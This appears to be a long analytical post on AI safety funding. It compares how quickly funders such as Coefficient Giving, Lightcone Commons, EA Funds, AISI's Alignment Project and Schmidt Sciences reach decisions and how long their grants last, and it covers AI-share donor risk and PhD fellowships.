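Four rounds a year still leave some applicants with a long wait. The first deadline was 22 August, with decisions due around 22 October, so someone who applied on the last day could expect an answer in two months. Someone who applied a day later would wait five months, until about 22 January, which is as long as the unlucky SFF applicant waited. Successful applicants should then get the money within about a month. Donors can change their minds until the end of a round, and the others can revise their choices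 in response. All donors must approve the final result, so any one of them could delay the decisions.

Habryka's answer for urgent projects is to let donors give budgets to "direct grantors", who can make grants immediately on their own judgement. For example, a direct grantor might give a team $10,000 two weeks after it applies. If the next round awards the team $60,000, $10,000 of that goes back into the grantor's budget and the team gets the other $50,000. If the round awards nothing, the team keeps the $10,000 and the grantor has less to give next time, although donors may refund part of a grant that came close to success.

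An initial $10,000 grant could give applicants much of the benefit of a fast decision without giving up the comparison between projects, because the team can start work right away and a wrong guess loses little money. But this arrangement also gives grantors a reason to back projects they expect the evaluators to like, which may work against the unusual ideas that fast grants are good at funding. Donors can correct for this by giving bigger budgets to grantors whose unpopular choices turn out well.

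Habryka eventually wants most successful applicants to get at least some money within one or two weeks, but he expected few direct grants in the first round. By November the Lightcone Commons website reported that the first round's grants had been decided, so any delay was no more than a few weeks. It is too early to know whether the grants were good.

### A rolling fund with little money

EA Funds is closing the LTFF, which has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each on average. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, takes applications at any time and has a full-time team. Most of its grants will be below $150,000. EA Funds says that quick and reliable answers are among its top priorities, because people who can't get funding in time may take a safer job or start a PhD instead. It hasn't promised a specific response time, and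 has warned applicants to expect slower answers in the first few months.

The table compares this kind of rolling review with the other arrangements.

| Route | Time to a decision | How the funder chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, spring 2026 guide | 1 to 3 months, or 4 to 6 if complex | Against its own standard |
| Coefficient, Tsimerman's institute | 12 days from the first conversation | Against its own standard |
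| SFF | Usually 2 to 3 months in earlier years, 5 in one case | Against the rest of the round |
| Lightcone Commons | 2 to 5 months, depending on when someone applies | Against other applications that the evaluators have read |
| LTFF, January 2022 to April 2023 | Median of 29 days | As applications arrived |
| Astralis and Macroscopic's call | Up to 8 weeks | As applications arrive |

The Transformative AI Fund can decide on each application without waiting for the others, but it started with only about $1 million. If it spent as fast as the LTFF did in 2022 and early 2023, that would last less than six weeks. EA Funds has been trying to raise much more, and has promised a first report on the fund's progress by the end of 2026. Until the fund has more money, a full-time team may mostly be able to speed up rejections.

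## Have funding commitments become shorter?

A fund with six weeks of money can't make two-year commitments, but Coefficient Giving can, and its largest grants still cover multiple years despite short timelines. By September 2026 its grantmakers had recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data on AI progress.

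### Stated lengths from 2022 to 2026

The table compares those two grants with older ones from the same funder. The older figures mostly come from Longterm Wiki, a reference site that reproduces Coefficient's grant descriptions. Its page *Alignment Research Center* records a grant to a nonprofit that studies how to align AI with human interests, and its page *Modulo Research* records an undated grant for experiments on language models. The site also lists a grant for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's work at the University of Texas. The Canadian grant appears in the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025).

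| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | November 2022 | $1.25 million | 2 years | $0.6 million |
| Modulo Research | 2025 or earlier | $408,255 | 2 years | $0.2 million |
| University of Texas at Austin | May 2025 | $1.65 million | 3 years | $0.55 million |
| Waterloo and Carleton professors | December 2025 | $412,500 | 2 years | $0.2 million |
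| Epoch AI | 2026 | $68 million | 3 years | $23 million |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | Over $70 million | 2 years | Over $35 million |

The two grants from 2026 run for two or three years, as the older ones did. The yearly amounts have changed far more. Redwood will get at least 56 times as much per year as the Alignment Research Center did, though that partly reflects differences between the two organisations. Epoch's earlier funding allows a fairer comparison. Coefficient Giving describes Epoch's new grant as more than double the support it gave Epoch over the previous four years, so Epoch received less than $8.5 million a year on average during that period.

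Six grants are too few to establish a trend, and Coefficient chose which of its 2026 grants to publicise. It could be giving three-year grants to the grantees it favours and six-month grants to everyone else. But the Redwood and Epoch grants are evidence against the assumption that a funder in a hurry will avoid long commitments, because a mistake about either would be very expensive.

Coefficient's reason is that organisations need time to expand, hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. A funder with this view will respond to short timelines by giving more per year. It has less reason to shorten its grants, since a two-year grant already covers much of a short timeline. Under the earlier model's three-year median, transformative AI has a 37% chance of arriving before a two-year grant ends and a 50% chance before a three-year grant ends.

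A grant's stated length also doesn't always match the time until the next grant. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025, less than a year before it announced the $70 million. Coefficient doesn't say whether the new total includes any of the old grant. The Alignment Research Center's two-year grant came eight months after an earlier one. A growing organisation can often go back for more money early. The stated length matters most if the funder loses interest, because it then determines how long the organisation can keep its staff.

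### What the grant databases leave out

A larger sample would help, but public databases record grant amounts much more reliably than lengths. Manifund counts 189 grants worth $324.3 million from Coefficient's main AI fund in 2025, and 75 worth $240.6 million in the first part of 2026. The average grant rose from $1.7 million to $3.2 million. Without lengths, we can't tell how much of the increase paid for bigger yearly budgets and how much for extra years. The public list omitted the $160 million grant to Resolution, which would raise the 2026 average to about $5.3 million.

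In Longterm Wiki's record of Aaronson's grant, the period field is empty and the three years appear only in the notes. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* gives the exact amount of a January 2025 grant (£845,790) but not its length. Building a proper sample would require reading hundreds of descriptions and leaving out grants like this one. If grantmakers tend to mention the length only when it is longer than a year, the sample would also make typical commitments look longer than they are.

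Manifund's wider database, Trace, combines records from many funders. AI assigned most of its subject labels, and some of its totals are guesses for funders that don't report their giving. Most of Coefficient's grants have termination dates, so it could answer the question for its own grants by publishing figures it already has.

### Resolution's $160 million

Coefficient's largest AI safety commitment, a grant to Resolution, has no publicly stated length. Coefficient promised a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs. Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, wants to make alignment research more mathematically rigorous and is relying heavily on AI to automate the theory. It says the grant was confirmed six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient.

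How long the money lasts will depend on how fast Resolution grows. The figures below are invented and are based on an assumed cost of $600,000 a year per staff member.

| | Slow growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40 | 70 |
| Yearly staff cost | $24 million | $42 million |
| Yearly computing cost | $12 million | $24 million |
| Total yearly cost | $36 million | $66 million |
| Time the $108 million base lasts | 3 years | 1.6 years |
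| Time the full $160 million lasts | Conditional money not released | 2.4 years |

In this example, the conditional money lets Resolution grow without running out of money after 19 months, but it doesn't give it a longer commitment than it would have had by staying small. A headline figure of $160 million can therefore make the recipient look more secure than it is.

The conditions probably made a six-week decision easier. Coefficient couldn't know how many strong researchers would join a new organisation, and a longer investigation might not have helped much. It can now wait to see how many do, and it keeps a third of the money if the hiring goes badly. In the meantime, however, it has to reserve $52 million that it could otherwise promise to others.

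Resolution gets a growth plan that it can show to recruits, and the base is large enough for it to make firm offers to dozens of people before meeting any condition. The small British nonprofit in the earlier example had no such base.

The value of the other $52 million to Resolution depends on how precisely the two sides wrote the conditions. A target of 30 researchers by a certain date would leave little to argue about. Computing needs are harder to define, and if Coefficient decides what the research needs, the second payment is close to an ordinary renewal. A hiring target can also tempt an organisation to hire weaker candidates. Resolution says it pays well above nonprofit and academic norms, which should help it attract strong candidates, but it can't match the shares that AI companies offer.

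Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now. Resolution already expects to need more money than this grant provides, and it hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once its methods have shown some success. It may well be negotiating its next grant long before it has spent this one.

### Individuals get less time

Grants to individuals often last only a few months. One of the Manifund grants described earlier paid for five weeks of philosophy, and another paid for three months of programming. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant was about $43,000. At the rate the programmer received, that would cover roughly six months of work, although some of the fund's grants paid for things other than living costs.

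This gap mostly predates the current worry about timelines. The Long-Term Future Fund's average covers grants since 2017, and the Alignment Research Center already had a two-year commitment in 2022. The largest grants have grown enormously since then, which makes the gap look new. Some grants still fall in the middle, such as those to Modulo and the Canadian professors, who received about $200,000 a year for two years, far less than Redwood but for the same length of time. An applicant's institution and record seem to affect the length of a grant more than the funder's timeline does, though this conclusion is tentative because it is based on a handful of cases.

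A grant of a few months can be a sensible trial for someone new to research, but it leaves very little time to find the next one. In spring 2026, Coefficient's ordinary process could take a little over four months from application to payment, so someone with a six-month grant would have to apply before the end of the second month to avoid a gap in funding, probably with no results to show. Some people do find further funding, as the founders of Timaeus did after the regrants that Manifund describes.

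Longer grants for individuals would be cheap by 2026 standards. Extending a hundred six-month grants to a year, at $40,000 per extension, would cost $4 million, or about six weeks of Redwood's new funding. Some of that money would go to people who turn out to be unsuited to research. A funder could limit the loss by extending only the grants that look promising after three months, which would still give those recipients more notice than they have now.

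### The FTX Future Fund

A long funding commitment also depends on the funder staying solvent. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders. It planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year and aimed to answer most applicants within about two weeks. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. On 10 November its whole team resigned and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

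Grantees who were still waiting for a payment didn't get it, even if they had already made commitments to their staff. Those who had been paid faced the risk that FTX's creditors might demand the money back. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, eventually agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

People who had never taken FTX money were affected too. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, invited applications from grantees who had lost their funding, but it also paused most new commitments in the area while it worked out how many of the field's projects it could still afford.

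The fund's speed didn't cause any of this. FTX would still have been insolvent if the fund had investigated each applicant for six months. The grantees needed to know more about the funder, but very few could have discovered a fraud that professional investors had missed.

*AI stocks could crash*, a 2024 post, warns that a fall in AI shares could hurt AI safety much as the 2022 crypto crash hurt effective altruism, but expresses hope that the effects would be milder. That hope is reasonable because an honest funder whose shares lose most of their value may have to cancel future payments, but its grantees can normally keep what they have already received.

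### Promises backed by AI shares

The older donors Chen suspects of being heavily exposed to AI include Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. This supports Chen's suspicion but does not show how much of their wealth is in AI now. Moskovitz matters most because, as Smith reports, he and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away.

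The new donors are much more exposed. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 for their first day of trading, 19 November. The table shows the main sums that might follow, across all causes. The figures come from Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

| Source of money | Estimated value | When it can move |
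|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion on 23 November 2026 | No timetable yet |
| Anthropic employees' pledged shares and the company's match | $76 billion at $95 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic co-founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | Already making grants |

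A grantmaker can't safely promise a 2029 salary based on these numbers. The shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund were worth about $94 billion when trading opened and $74 billion two trading days later. That $20 billion loss is about twenty times what Coefficient expects to spend on catastrophic risks in all of 2026. In its filing, Anthropic calls the co-founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Employees may put their shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement.

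Some shares will reach the market sooner. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists up to 303 million that holders can sell from 15 December, with further batches in January and February, and argues that so many sales could push the price down. The Associated Press (2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, and that charities aren't counting on an immediate windfall.

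The OpenAI Foundation has sped up its giving from a very low start. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025% of the value of its stake. According to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*, it approved $1 billion in the eight months to December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million. Virtually all of its $167 billion in assets is OpenAI shares and rights to more of them. OpenAI still hasn't gone public, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI has lowered the valuation it is seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion.

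Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. The recipients of Anthropic's first gifts around the time of the listing, which did not come from the Public Benefit Fund, included a food bank, a homeless shelter and a firefighters' toy programme. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how large his own organisation would become, because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals. A funder in that position can reasonably hire staff in preparation for growth, but it would be rash to sign long grants that depend on that growth.

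Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. This dependence also weakens the usual protection against losing a funder, which is to have several. The biomedical labs with several grants kept spending steadily when one renewal was late. But if an AI safety group has grants from Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and a few Anthropic employees, a fall in AI shares could make all of them cut back at once.

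### How bad would a crash be?

The commenters on Chen's list of questions disagreed about how much a crash would matter. One of them relayed an estimate of a 10% chance of an 80% fall within two years, which looks high but not absurd. *AI stocks could crash* used the volatility implied by option prices to estimate that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, had about a 15% chance of losing more than half its value within a year. On the same assumptions, the chance of an 80% loss within two years is roughly 4%. But extreme falls happen more often than this kind of calculation implies, and a newly listed company may be more volatile than Nvidia was.

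One commenter suggested that the loss might be tolerable, because funding would be worth much less in that world. A crash would probably mean that AI was progressing more slowly than investors had hoped, which would give safety researchers more time. But donors could lose their money while AI kept improving. Chen replied that the government might, for example, shut down Anthropic in favour of a competitor. Cheap rival models could also destroy the company's profits.

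A five-year project is most likely to finish in time if transformative AI takes longer than people expect, but in that case AI shares would probably fall, and a funder might have to cancel the fourth and fifth years. Another commenter had heard Anthropic employees say that an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy, in which case donors from other industries might not be able to replace the lost funding.

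A funder can protect its grantees from most of this, though doing so has drawbacks. Suppose it owns $100 million of AI shares and promises $20 million a year for three years. It sells $20 million of shares to make the first payment, and the rest then lose 80% of their value. It now has $16 million and still owes $40 million. If it had instead sold $60 million of shares at the start, it could have made the first payment and put the other $40 million in safe bonds, and the crash wouldn't have affected the grant. It could also pay all three years up front, but it would then find it much harder to stop a project that wasn't working.

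A funder that holds bonds misses out on growth if the shares do well. If the shares gained 20% a year, the rate Cook and Corlouer assumed for the near future, and bonds paid 4%, setting aside $40 million would cost the funder $6.4 million in the first year. Setting aside only the second year's $20 million, and deciding about the third year later, would halve that cost and still give the team two years of funding it could rely on.

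## How quickly can open calls bring university researchers into alignment work?

Most professors would keep their jobs if AI shares crashed, because their universities pay most of their salaries. This makes universities a fairly stable place for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. But many economists, statisticians and mathematicians who could help have never met an AI safety grantmaker. To reach them, a funder usually has to announce an open call and wait for applications.

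The Alignment Project, a fund led by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), announced its first winners just under seven months after opening its call. Any university that needed new staff then had to hire them.

### The first round's timetable

Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist when the call opened and later left to lead Resolution, warned in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough" compared with AI development. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set out a timetable that was quick for a government fund.

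| Stage | Planned date | Weeks after opening |
|---|---|---|
| Call opens | 30 July 2025 | 0 |
| Deadline for short applications | 10 September | 6 |
| Shortlist | 17 September | 7 |
| Deadline for full applications | 15 October | 11 |
| Decisions | 5 to 19 November | 14 to 16 |
| Research starts | By about 17 December | 20 |

The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, 13 weeks after the last planned decision date, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). The ELLIS Institute (2026), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, had already announced its grant on 10 February, and the government timed its news for an international AI summit in India. The decisions may therefore have been less late than the announcement.

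The number of applications may have caused some of the delay. AISI received more than 800 and had allowed one week for shortlisting, or about 160 per working day.

The fund also grew from £15 million to £27 million as new partners joined. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that the company's contribution paid for more of the proposals reviewers had already vetted, without a new selection process. With an average grant of about £450,000, the extra £12 million paid for roughly 27 of the 60 projects.

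If AISI delayed its decisions in order to raise this money, the delay was probably worth it. Under the earlier model's three-year median, a 13-week wait reduces a project's expected value by about 6%, while the new money let AISI fund about 80% more projects. But AISI could have avoided most of the loss by funding the best 33 projects in November and the others as money arrived.

### Who applied and who won

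The applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 applications, about one in eight, and funded 60, from only eight countries. It therefore funded about 7.5% of all applications and 59% of those it shortlisted.

The first-stage application was short, with up to 500 words to describe the problem, 500 for the expected results and their timing, and 200 for the budget. If each took ten hours, the 800 applications together took four to five years of one person's working time, a modest amount of time for allocating £27 million.

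Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to improve their proposals with a "research sponsor" from AISI. The sponsors gave applicants some of the help that Coefficient Giving's grantmakers provide during an investigation. They didn't sit on the final panel, because AISI worried that they would argue for the proposals they had worked on.

Funding the 41 shortlisted proposals that didn't win would cost about £18 million at the average grant size. Another funder could assess them much faster than it could run its own call, if the applicants agreed and AISI shared its reviews. Some of the 41 will have lost for good reasons, but OpenAI's contribution shows that a late donor can use a completed review.

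Other funders have tried to save time in the first stage. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that a British call for cybersecurity research used AI to reject half the applications before a person saw them. Similar screening would have made AISI's one-week target much easier to meet. But if the software favours proposals that resemble existing alignment research, it could reject the proposals from other disciplines that a call was meant to attract.

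### Theory from outside the field

Several of the winning projects apply ideas from other disciplines. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using mechanism design, which studies how to write rules so that people pursuing their own goals still produce a good result. They and their colleagues are studying which rules and incentives would keep a capable AI system safe, and when the system should remember or forget past events. Economists' usual models of human institutions leave out the option of forgetting because a company can't make an employee forget a conversation, but it can build an AI system that does.

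Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Many sets of numbers may fit the training data well, and which set an ordinary optimiser will reach is hard to predict. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimiser whose results follow a known probability distribution. In principle, researchers could use it to estimate how likely training is to produce a particular kind of model, and to change those odds. The project will test whether the method works at a meaningful scale and whether it can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions.

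Another Stanford professor, Ben Van Roy, will build a general mathematical model of how training could produce a catastrophically dangerous AI system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

These projects support EA Funds' case for open applications, since few grantmakers would have thought to contact a theorist of auctions or optimisers. But the call also funded people already in the field, such as one of the ELLIS Institute's three winners, who already led a research group on AI safety and alignment. AISI's announcement doesn't show how many of the 60 projects brought someone new into alignment research.

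AISI encouraged applications from people who were just beginning to explore alignment, but it also told career changers that they were less likely to succeed without evidence of having delivered work in the field. It wouldn't pay for training because it expected teams to already have the skills they needed. An economist, for example, could use the grant to pay for research time but not for a machine learning course.

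### How long a project could last

AISI changed its advice on project length two weeks after the call opened. The first version of AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), dated 30 July, recommended 4 to 6 months and said AISI would consider longer projects case by case. *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* also assumed 4 to 6 months. The second version of the questions, dated 13 August, kept this recommendation only for projects AISI funded directly and recommended 6 to 24 months for the rest. *How to apply* gives 6 to 24 months for most projects, with a default of one year.

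Judging by the winners' grants, even the government's own money wasn't limited to six months. The ELLIS Institute received two years of funding from AISI's parent department, enough for five full-time researchers. Two Canadian professors each received $165,000 for one year from another coalition member, with the option of a second year, according to Amii (2026), the institute where they are fellows.

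The change was sensible, but it came only four weeks before the deadline. A theorist who had an idea for a two-year project and read the first version might reasonably have decided not to apply.

PhD students couldn't normally lead a project, because the lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host institution for the full length of the grant. They could take part as collaborators, or lead if their university employed them. If a shortlisted proposal named an ineligible student as lead, AISI planned to ask the team to choose a different lead. The grant could pay a student for work on the project, but it wasn't meant to cover a full four-year PhD. Independent researchers could also apply, and AISI would try to find them a host organisation.

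### What happens after the university gets a yes

Suppose a university wins a £360,000 grant for a one-year project, with £300,000 for salaries and £60,000 for overheads such as office rent and finance staff.

The university first has to sign a contract. AISI's documents gave different deadlines for returning it, either one week or two, and AISI typically wouldn't negotiate the terms. This rules out months of bargaining between lawyers, but a university that objects to a clause may have to turn down the grant. AISI linked to its standard agreement on the application page, so universities could check it before the funding decision. The agreement ends if the professor moves to another university.

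Overheads can cause a second delay. AISI offered a flat rate of 20% of salary costs, which is where the £60,000 comes from, and it could process grants that used this rate much faster. A university that puts its real overheads at 40% could ask for £120,000 instead, but AISI would have to review the calculation. The professor would probably prefer to start sooner, while the finance office may prefer the extra £60,000.

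Hiring can take longer than either. At AISI's webinar in August 2025, applicants pointed out that starting within two weeks of a decision left no time to recruit. AISI told them to include recruitment in their project plans and said it could accept a later start. That gives applicants time to recruit but doesn't make the research happen any sooner. If a university heard on 10 February, took four weeks to sign and start, and then needed six months to recruit a postdoc, the postdoc would arrive in September 2026, more than 13 months after the call opened. At the three-year median, the project would lose about 23% of its expected value after a wait that long, compared with 9% if a team already in place had started on the planned date in December.

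A funder in a hurry therefore has good reason to favour labs that already employ the people the project needs, but these will often be labs already working on alignment. A lab new to alignment may have to hire someone who knows machine learning before the project can begin.

The professor's own time can also be hard to free up. AISI would pay for it, but universities often assign teaching months ahead, so a professor who gets a grant in February may not be able to drop a course before the autumn.

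Finally, AISI pays monthly in arrears, so the university spends the money first and claims it back. In the example, it spends about £30,000 a month. If each claim takes a further month to process, the university can be owed up to £60,000 at any time. A large university can manage this easily, but a new nonprofit with one month's reserves can't. AISI would consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

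Payment also depends on reports against agreed milestones. Milestones are easy to set for building a dataset, but nobody can promise to prove a theorem by month four. If a project can't finish, AISI may end the funding or ask for part of it back unless there is a good reason. A failed proof may well count as one, but a cautious theorist might still promise simulations and a survey of existing work instead of a proof, as Manso's theory of failure and reward predicts.

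### How other calls compare

AISI's smaller Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project. According to AISI's *Grants* page, applicants could expect a first answer within two to four weeks, about two weeks to revise the proposal, and a decision within another four weeks. The whole process would take at most about ten weeks, and AISI read proposals without waiting for a common deadline. AISI originally planned to pay only when a project was complete, but later switched to monthly payments to help smaller organisations, according to the government's listing for the *AISI Challenge Fund*.

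Schmidt Sciences, a partner in the Alignment Project, ran a larger call, Science of Trustworthy AI, in 2026. It opened on 18 February, according to Granted AI, and closed on 17 May. Schmidt Sciences promised decisions in "Summer 2026" without giving a specific date. A decision at the end of August would have come about 28 weeks after the call opened, close to the Alignment Project's 29 weeks from opening to announcement.

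These grants last one to three years and provide up to $1 million in the lower tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in the upper tier. A second Schmidt call, for a pilot programme on detecting deceptive behaviour inside AI models, offered $300,000 to $1 million over one to three years, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*.

As in the earlier model, the longer grants reduce the harm from slow hiring. Schmidt also asks applicants what they would learn if the project failed, which makes it easier to propose a project that might fail. But it prefers collaborations between several labs, which may need more contracts. It also caps overheads at 10%, so the university in the example above, which puts its overheads at 40% of salaries, would have to cover most of the difference itself.

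Universities' internal deadlines can also leave researchers less time to apply. Tel Aviv University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI RFP* set an internal deadline of 10 May, a week before Schmidt's own. University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences- Science of Trustworthy AI* gave a deadline of 8 May and asked applicants to fill in a form so the university could assign them an administrator. AISI avoided some of this delay by accepting first-stage applications before the university had given all its approvals.

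For comparison, the table includes the NIH's standard grant for medical research.

| Call | Time to a decision | Length of project |
|---|---|---|
| AISI Challenge Fund | Up to about 10 weeks from application (planned) | Not fixed in the published summary |
| Alignment Project, as planned | 8 to 10 weeks from the deadline | 6 to 24 months, default 1 year |
| Alignment Project, as it happened | Up to 23 weeks from the deadline | 2 years at the ELLIS Institute, 1 year plus an optional second for two Canadian projects |
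| Schmidt Sciences, Science of Trustworthy AI | About 2 to 15 weeks from the deadline, if "summer" means June to August | 1 to 3 years |
| Standard NIH grant | 200 to 600 days, by the estimate of Fast Grants' founders | Typically 3 to 5 years |

Even with its delay, the Alignment Project was faster than the low end of the NIH estimate, though its grants are usually much shorter.

### The gap before the next call

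AISI told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for a future round. In February 2026 it announced that the next round would open that summer, and AISI's *Our priority research areas* repeated the plan. But AISI later said on *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It has set no dates, budget or project lengths for a second round. The Challenge Fund closed on 1 August 2025 (Contracts Finder, 2025), so applicants can't use it instead.

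A researcher who missed the September 2025 deadline by a day would wait almost 16 months for a similar call, until at least January 2027. At the three-year median, that wait reduces a project's expected value by about 26%, more than four times the loss from the 13-week delay in the first round. A funder could therefore help newcomers more by opening a call every six months than by cutting a few weeks from each decision. Predictable dates would also let a professor arrange teaching and line up a postdoc in advance.

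AISI may soon have more money for university research. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But AISI also has to test new AI models before their release, and that work may take priority.

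## Does a five-year PhD still make sense to fund?

AISI didn't design the Alignment Project to fund whole PhDs, and only a few AI safety funders have offered fellowships that do. These fellowships are among the longest commitments an individual in the field can get, and among the slowest to lead to research, because most universities admit PhD students once a year.

### A yearly start and a long promise

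Many machine learning programmes close applications in mid-December for a start the following September, according to *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024), a post for junior safety researchers. Someone who decides in January 2027 to do a PhD would therefore usually start in September 2028, 20 months later. Dates are similar in Europe, where ELLIS (2026), a network of AI researchers that runs a PhD programme across the continent, took applications only in October and will announce decisions in late February or March.

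The degree then takes three to seven years, depending mostly on the country. A funder that picks a fellow this winter for a five-year PhD commits money until the summer of 2032. With the earlier model's three-year median for transformative AI, the student has about a 27% chance of graduating before it arrives.

A quick funding decision doesn't usually let a student start a PhD sooner, because the student still has to wait for the university. But a commenter on the post says some British programmes have spring deadlines for applicants who bring their own funding. A funder that answers in six weeks could save those applicants a year.

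### The Buterin fellowship

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, has offered the best-known of these fellowships. It named the programme after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists the terms:

- tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension
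- a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada
- a $10,000 fund for research expenses such as travel and computing

This comes to $210,000 over five years, plus tuition. FLI also refunded shortlisted applicants' fees for up to five PhD programmes.

FLI thinks that working for a company that is racing to build AGI and isn't pushing for strong binding regulation does more harm than good, even on a safety team. It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It therefore set an unusual condition that fellows who join such a company within two years of completing the fellowship must give half of their gross pay to charity, including half of any shares or bonuses.

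The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists 17 technical PhD fellows, eight of them in the class of 2022 and two or three in each class since. The last deadline was 21 November 2025. FLI took no applications in autumn 2026 and has no date for reopening. It said it was pausing to reflect on the programme and reassess its direction, and didn't mention AI timelines. FLI's *Fellowships* shows that the pause also covers its postdoctoral fellowships and its PhD fellowships on US-China AI governance, so there is little reason to think FLI paused because of doubts about five-year technical PhDs in particular.

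Even if FLI reopened next autumn on its old timetable, new fellows would start in autumn 2028.

### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Coefficient Giving ran a similar programme under its old name, Open Philanthropy. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) advertised the final round, which offered up to five years of support, including a $40,000 yearly stipend, tuition and fees. New and current PhD students could apply, even if they already had funding.

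The sums below come from Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. The early class sizes come from *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) by Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and from Good Ventures' announcements of the 2019 and 2020 classes.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | Over 180 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | Over 175 | $2,325,000 |
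| 2020 | 10 | Over 380 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 4 or 5 | 397 | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | Not given | $1,840,000 |

The totals are estimates, partly because tuition changes. Good Ventures originally gave $1,135,000 for the first class. The size of the 2021 class is uncertain because Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) announces four fellows and then profiles five.

The programme cost about $8.7 million for roughly 40 people, or a little over $200,000 each. The total is less than 1% of what Coefficient expects to give for AI safety in 2026, so a large funder could easily afford to run it again.

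Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022) describes the fellowship's last class, chosen that April. FLI paid half the cost for the five of its eleven fellows who were also Buterin fellows. Open Philanthropy listed no later class and doesn't appear to have explained why.

Money is one possible reason the fellowship ended. Berger (2023) says in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that the funder's available assets lost almost half their value during 2022 and that it was rethinking how to divide its giving between causes. But Berger doesn't mention the fellowship, and the funder still expected its total grants to grow in 2023. The funder also closed a much shorter programme for individuals, a two-year award that stopped taking applications in September 2023 (Coefficient Giving, *The Century Fellowship*). Nothing public shows that short timelines led it to close either programme.

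### What students can still apply for

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* is open until 20 December 2026. The foundation is a charity that funds research on how AI systems and people with different goals can cooperate. It has become less generous with living costs since its first round:

- For 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation offered up to $40,000 a year for living expenses, plus tuition. It planned to renew this every year for the whole PhD, although the questions and answers on the same page give a limit of three years.
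- For 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation set a three-year maximum for everyone and kept the living-cost money for exceptional candidates.
- For 2027, its summary offers budgets for computing, conferences and wellbeing, and doesn't mention a living stipend.

The Cooperative AI Foundation named 14 fellows from 240 applications (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, 2026). It promised living costs to the top 1% of applicants, or two or three people. The fellowship improves the other fellows' PhDs but doesn't fund them, so they need another source of income.

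Coefficient Giving still funds whole degrees through grants to individuals. According to its *Career development and transition funding*, people can apply at any time with a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, and Coefficient aims to answer within six weeks. One grant paid for Cecil Abungu's PhD on law and AI at Cambridge. Abungu says other paid work would probably have been necessary without it.

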